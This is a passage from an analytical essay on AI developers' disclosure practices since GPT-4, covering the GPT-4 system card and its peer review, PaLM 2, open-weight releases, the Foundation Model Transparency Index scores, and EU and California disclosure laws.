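The other outside experts faced similar limits. OpenAI gave them early versions of GPT-4 and unfinished forms of the launch version. The system card gives a date for only one adversarial test of the launch version, an internal one on 10 March, four days before release.

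Ray also wrongly credited the Center with a test in which GPT-4, connected to search tools, looked for purchasable chemicals similar to a cancer drug. OpenAI attributed that work to a different tester and presented it as separate from the Center's. Ray wrote that an attempt to buy one of the chemicals failed, but according to the card as now posted, the order arrived. The sentence he quoted differs slightly from the current wording, so OpenAI may have revised the passage after he read it.

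Outsiders could repeat some of OpenAI's safety measurements. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a public set of prompts, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. Anyone with access to both models could try the same prompts. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 responded to requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5, but that figure came from internal tests. Without access to the early version of GPT-4, outsiders could not measure how much the safeguards had changed the model.

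### A peer review after the fact

In *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card*, Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues (2024) reviewed OpenAI's documents much as a journal's reviewers would have. Twelve reviewers from six countries, with backgrounds including medicine, law and computer science, read the documents separately and then combined their comments. PLOS Digital Health published the review ten months after GPT-4's release. Because OpenAI had already released the documents, the reviewers could not make publication depend on its answers, and so lacked much of a reviewer's usual power.

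They praised the system card and the effort OpenAI had put into testing. Their main criticism was that without details of the training data, nobody could be confident about the model's biases. They also wanted to know who had rated GPT-4's answers during training and under what instructions, since the raters' preferences shape what the model treats as a good answer. Ray did not raise this point in his main article. It is a good one because a user can discover that GPT-4 favours certain answers, but needs the instructions to tell whether OpenAI intended it.

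Gallifant and colleagues warned that a company auditing itself may share its findings selectively. The source files of early drafts gave them some evidence, showing that OpenAI had greatly shortened the material on toxic content. The cuts don't prove that OpenAI was hiding something, since authors shorten drafts for many reasons.

The review has its own weaknesses. It assessed the documents but did not test the model. It also repeated the top-10% claim and extended it to "numerous bodies of knowledge", although GPT-4 scored between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on one English literature exam, according to OpenAI's own results.

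### What more access would add

In October 2023 Ray returned to the subject in *There's big risk in not knowing what OpenAI is building*, his article on the paper by La Malfa and colleagues. They studied language models as a service, which run on a company's servers and which customers can reach only through a website or programming interface. Ray reported four problems: accessibility, replicability, comparability and trustworthiness. A later version of the paper mostly uses "reliability" instead of "comparability".

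Accessibility is largely about money. La Malfa and colleagues note that companies charge by the token, and that the same text can cost up to fifteen times as much in some languages as in English because it takes more tokens. Ray instead introduced accessibility as a problem of secret code, which he said benefits huge companies. The passage he quoted makes nearly the opposite point, that a small company that releases its code may lose its advantage to rivals with more computing power.

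Replicability means being able to repeat an experiment and get the same result. OpenAI removed an older version of GPT-3.5 from its list of available models in May 2023, so researchers who had tested it could no longer repeat their work. Even a current model can give different answers to the same question when its randomness setting is zero. Models are also hard to compare, because test material may have appeared in their training data and because companies train on different collections of customers' prompts. Trustworthiness is hard to check because the methods for explaining a model's output from its internal calculations require access to those calculations. A customer can ask the model to explain its output, but the model generates that explanation the same way it generates any other text.

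Ray was only partly right to present the paper as being about OpenAI's "sudden swing to secrecy" with GPT-4. Knowing GPT-4's size or architecture would not bring back a withdrawn model or reduce the price of a token. Those problems come from the company's control of the running model, which OpenAI already had with GPT-3, even though it described that model in detail. Contamination is the problem that follows most directly from what OpenAI stopped disclosing in 2023.

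In the version of their paper that Ray reported, La Malfa and colleagues wanted companies to release their source code, or at least show it to auditors and other testers who agreed not to share it. They also wanted companies to keep older models available, and journals and conferences to discourage research on models without such precautions. Finally, they proposed that companies publish a log of model versions with a hash of each version's parameters, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one parameter did. Researchers could then see that a model had changed without learning anything useful about its parameters. They would still have to trust that the company was running the version it had logged, and the log would not let them test an old version.

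Keeping old models available also carries a risk, as La Malfa and colleagues acknowledge. Companies fix weaknesses in newer versions, but people could still exploit them in the old ones. Restricting old versions to approved researchers would reduce that risk, but fewer people could then check the companies' claims.

Black-box tests do find faults, which is a good reply to the whole complaint. The same paper cites outside studies that found language biases in these services, wrong answers to questions that people get right, and prompts that defeat the safeguards. Martínez reproduced half of a bar exam score with such tests. Others can often reproduce a fault once a tester has found it, whatever the company has disclosed. A negative result is harder to interpret, because a different prompt or some fine-tuning might have revealed the ability being tested. The Alignment Research Center's result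 was negative, so its limited access matters a good deal.

Outsiders could verify some achievements without any disclosure about the model. If a model wrote a mathematical proof in a form that lets a computer check every step, mathematicians could confirm it without knowing the model's size or training data. But an auditor couldn't use the proof to work out how often the model makes mistakes or what it might help someone do.

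## Ray's later reporting, and what developers disclose now

Bengio expected market pressure to push companies towards secrecy. If he was right, OpenAI's competitors would follow its example. Ray found his first case within two months, when Google announced PaLM 2, the language model behind its chatbot Bard, in May 2023. He compared its technical report with Google's paper on the first PaLM, published a year earlier.

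### Google's PaLM 2

Ray wrote in *Google follows OpenAI in saying almost nothing about its new PaLM 2* that Google had spent several hundred words of the first PaLM paper on new techniques. The PaLM 2 report runs to 92 pages but covers the model's design in one entry of an appendix table. After mentioning the Transformer and three sizes of model, the entry ends: "Further details of model size and architecture are withheld from external publication." OpenAI had at least given reasons for withholding details, but Google gave none there. Google's *Introducing PaLM 2* lists four sizes by name only, from Gecko, which can run on a phone, up to Unicorn.

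"Almost nothing" is unfair to the report, as the second half of Ray's own article shows. Google disclosed that the largest PaLM 2 was "significantly smaller" than the largest PaLM but used more training compute. It also published its own measurements, which other developers could use, of how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text. These roughly confirmed a rule that DeepMind researchers had proposed in 2022.

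Google's comparisons with the first PaLM also give away more than they seem to, because the size of that model is public. TechCrunch put it at 540 billion parameters. Within a week of the announcement, CNBC's *Google's newest A.I. model uses nearly five times more text data* (2023) supplied another number that Google had kept back, the growth in training text. If that figure applies to the largest PaLM 2, the rule $C \approx 6ND$ gives a lower limit on its size. More compute than PaLM means a larger product of parameters and tokens, so

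$$N_{\text{PaLM 2}} > N_{\text{PaLM}} \times \frac{D_{\text{PaLM}}}{D_{\text{PaLM 2}}} \approx \frac{540}{5} = 108 \text{ billion}$$

The largest PaLM 2 therefore had between about 108 and 540 billion parameters. If a business reporter could get the data figure in a week, a well-connected competitor probably could too, so the secrecy may have kept more information from academics than from Google's rivals.

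Ray wrote that Google's change of practice was "clearly a response" to OpenAI, but he cited nobody at Google. The timing fits, the two companies withheld much the same information, and TechCrunch also remarked on the similarity. But PaLM 2 powered a direct competitor to ChatGPT, so both companies could have been reacting to the same market, rather than Google copying OpenAI's report. LeCun's February remark that Google was perhaps already publishing less favours this second explanation. Ray also wrongly dated GPT-4 to April instead of March.

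### Two companies that sold the alternative

Some companies did the opposite. On 28 March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4, Cerebras, which makes AI computers built around very large chips, released seven language models with between 111 million and 13 billion parameters. It published the weights, code and training details under a licence that allows commercial reuse. It had trained the models on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte collection of text from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, so anyone could search the training data for a test question. Ray covered the release in *AI pioneer Cerebras opens up generative AI where OpenAI goes dark* (2023).

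These models were small, though, and the largest had about a thirteenth of GPT-3's parameters. Under the DeepMind rule, a model needs roughly 20 tokens of training text per parameter. For 13 billion parameters, that means 260 billion tokens and about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations, a fifteenth of what GPT-3 took. Cerebras showed that a company could publish everything about a model of that size, but it did not have to give away anything comparable to GPT-4.

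Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, told Ray that training had become so expensive that companies like OpenAI treated their models as a strategic asset. He called withholding them "a very reasonable strategy", but objected that it makes for "a less interesting ecosystem" and slows research in the long run. He thought Cerebras could publish because its machines made training cheap. If he is right, we should expect companies to become more secretive as their models become more expensive to train.

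Feldman was also advertising to people who needed computers to train their own models. Cerebras promoted its models as the first of their size that a company had trained without graphics processors. Despite his disagreement with OpenAI, Cerebras and OpenAI were working together less than three years later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts First Model Using Chips From Nvidia Rival Cerebras* (2026).

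In *Why open source is essential to allaying AI fears* (2023), Ray reported the case for open source that Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, made to customers. Mostaque argued that hospitals, schools and banks hold most of the valuable data and cannot hand it to "black-box models". Ray made the commercial motive clear, summing up the business plan as being "the leader of open" while everyone else stayed closed.

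Mostaque raised two concerns that need different remedies. A bank worried about sending customer records to another company needs only the model's weights, because it can then run the model on its own computers. It would also need the training data to "know everything that's inside it", as Mostaque put it. His plan addressed both concerns, since he wanted base models trained on open data, to which businesses would add licensed data and their own.

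Ray described Stability AI as part of a wider movement that was stepping in where OpenAI had gone silent. He included Meta's LLaMA in that movement and called it open source. Meta had released LLaMA in February, before GPT-4, so it can't have been a response to the GPT-4 report. It was also wrong to call LLaMA open source, because Meta gave the first version's weights to researchers who applied for them. Even Llama 2, released in July and more freely available, was "never open source" according to OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026).

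### Three years of the Transparency Index

Ray worked from individual examples, but in October 2023 university researchers published *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the first attempt to score the whole industry on transparency. A foundation model is a large model that many products can build on. The index gives each developer up to 100 points, one for each piece of information it discloses about its main model. In the first two editions, 32 points were for what goes into a model, such as data, labour and compute, 33 were for the model and its risks, and 35 were for how the company distributes it and how people use it.

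| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest score | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | One of four well above average |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | 49 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | 35 |

The total score is a poor test of whether the secrecy Ray described has spread. OpenAI placed high in 2023 even though Ray had called one of its models "a complete enigma". A company could withhold everything he complained was missing and still earn points for its usage policies, safety tests and terms of service.

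The trend in the totals is also hard to interpret. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) reports that Rishi Bommasani, who leads the index, saw companies becoming less transparent when the first edition came out. One edition could not show a trend, and the average score rose by 21 points in the next. Much of the rise came from a change in procedure. In 2023 the researchers collected public information themselves, but in 2024 they asked companies for reports, which the companies used to publish information they had not disclosed before.

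For the third edition, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, kept only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged and made several stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time, all of which did badly: DeepSeek got 32, Alibaba 26, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Without these four the average would have been

$$\frac{13 \times 40.69 - (32 + 26 + 14 + 14)}{9} \approx 49$$

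So the newcomers account for about half of the 17-point fall from 2024, and the stricter questions must account for some of the rest.

Changes at particular companies are better evidence of a decline. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) recounts that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and that Google released its documents on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers asked questions. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to prepare a report. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a figure of 30% for the next edition.

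The answers to individual questions test Ray's prediction more directly than the total scores, and they mostly support it. In 2025, six of the 13 companies (OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Mistral, xAI and Midjourney) scored zero on the questions about the model itself, which include its size and architecture. Five of the 13 disclosed how much training data they had used, and only two, IBM and the business software company Writer, disclosed the compute for the final training run. Wan and colleagues also found that developers were most secretive about compute for the models that outsiders believe used the most, as one would expect from Feldman's reasoning.

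No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. OpenAI had done better on this in 2023, when it published contamination figures for GPT-4's exams.

The index's 2025 entry for OpenAI covers o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives o3 one point on the first 28 questions, which concern data and compute. OpenAI earned it by naming its web crawler and explaining how websites can block it. OpenAI described its training data in slightly more detail than it had for GPT-4. The o3 system card adds information from users, human trainers and researchers to the public and licensed material, but it gives no amounts and names no sources. OpenAI was among the more open companies on safety. It was one of four that tested for risks before release and published the results at launch,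 and one of three that published evidence on whether their safeguards worked. The GPT-4 report had the same strengths and gaps.

The scores also give some support to Mostaque's claim that business customers would insist on knowing more. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. IBM disclosed that one of its models cost about $10 million. But Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights, so customers can get a good deal of information without access to a model's weights. Stability AI, which was well above average in 2023, did not respond to the researchers in 2025.

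### What open weights leave out

By the end of 2025 the most prominent open models were Chinese. ZDNET's *China's open AI models are in a dead heat with the West* (2025) reported that these models had caught up with American ones and that China led in openness.

ZDNET was a little more confident about the race than its source, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, which said that Chinese models "seem to have caught up or even pulled ahead". By September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranked four closed models at the top, followed directly by four open ones, and put open models about four months behind on average.

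"Openness" in these comparisons usually means that people can download the weights. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) cautions that most of the models it calls open are open only in that sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for an account of the training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with such an account. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored below OpenAI in the 2025 index. They disclosed much more about their models' design, and the size of their training data, but OpenAI disclosed far more about risks.

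In August 2025, OpenAI released a pair of models called gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. This came two years after Sutskever had told The Verge that the company's earlier openness was a mistake. The release disclosed the models' size and architecture, which OpenAI had withheld for GPT-4. Both would have been hard to withhold this time, because anyone who has the files can count the parameters, and nobody can run them without knowing the architecture. OpenAI described the training text only as trillions of tokens with an emphasis on science, coding and general knowledge. When Cerebras and Core42 began offering the larger gpt-oss model to customers, an OpenAI executive called it "our best and most usable open model", a comparison that excluded the stronger models OpenAI kept closed.

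OpenAI could keep the data secret because a model's weights contain no list of what it learned from. Training adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of text and keeps no record of which text caused which adjustment. The finished file is also far too small to hold the data. In Ray's article, Mostaque described Stable Diffusion, his company's image generator, as 100,000 gigabytes of images compressed into a two-gigabyte file, or one byte of model for every 50,000 bytes of images. Most of the detail is lost, and an engineer cannot reverse the training to recover it.

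Researchers can still look for traces of a text by giving a model the opening of a book and checking whether it continues word for word, or by measuring whether it predicts a passage suspiciously well. A long exact match is strong evidence that the passage, or a copy of it, was in the training data. A failure to match proves little, because a model may have been trained on a text once and retained almost nothing of it. Downloaded weights solve the problem of withdrawn models that La Malfa and colleagues described, since nobody can take the file back, but an outsider still can't rule out contamination.

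A few developers do publish the data. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, lists EleutherAI and the non-profit institute Ai2 among them, and counts the chipmaker Nvidia as a partial case because it releases much, but not all, of its data. Mozilla adds a public consortium in Switzerland. Several of these developers have no model business to protect, which fits Bengio's expectation that academics would keep sharing no matter what companies did.

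The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) describes "a surge of openness" this year. That is true of weights, partly because of competition. In July, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that companies were already leaving expensive models for cheaper Chinese ones before the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3. Sutskever had given competition as a reason for secrecy, but a company trying to catch up can use free weights to win customers from the leaders.

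### What the law makes public

Two laws now require some disclosure, but much of it goes to officials. Under the European Union's AI Act, every developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must publish a summary of its training data. Wan and colleagues point out that this applies whether or not the developer has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which Bommasani helped write. The requirement took effect for new models on 2 August 2025, with penalties from a year later. On the official template, developers list the main sources and give the amount of text only in broad ranges, so a reader can learn roughly where the data came from but can't check it for a particular test question.

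Under the Act, developers must also document the model's architecture, parameter count, training compute and energy use, but they don't have to publish this information. They must give it to the EU's AI Office if it asks, and give part of it to companies that build products on the model. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence can skip this documentation unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they must still publish the data summary.

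California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, addresses catastrophic risks from models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of their risk assessments and of what outside evaluators did. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

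| Information | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and parameter count | To the regulator on request | Not required |
| Training compute | To the regulator on request | Not required |
| Training data | Public summary; more to the regulator on request | Not required |
| Risk assessments | To the regulator, for the most powerful models | Public summary |
| Serious incidents | To the regulator, for the most powerful models | To the state |

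SB 53 also allows developers to redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or public safety, which were OpenAI's two reasons for secrecy in 2023. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify the removal, as far as they can without revealing the information.

If OpenAI released GPT-4 in Europe today, it would have to publish a summary of the training data. It could still keep the architecture, size, hardware, compute and training method from the public.
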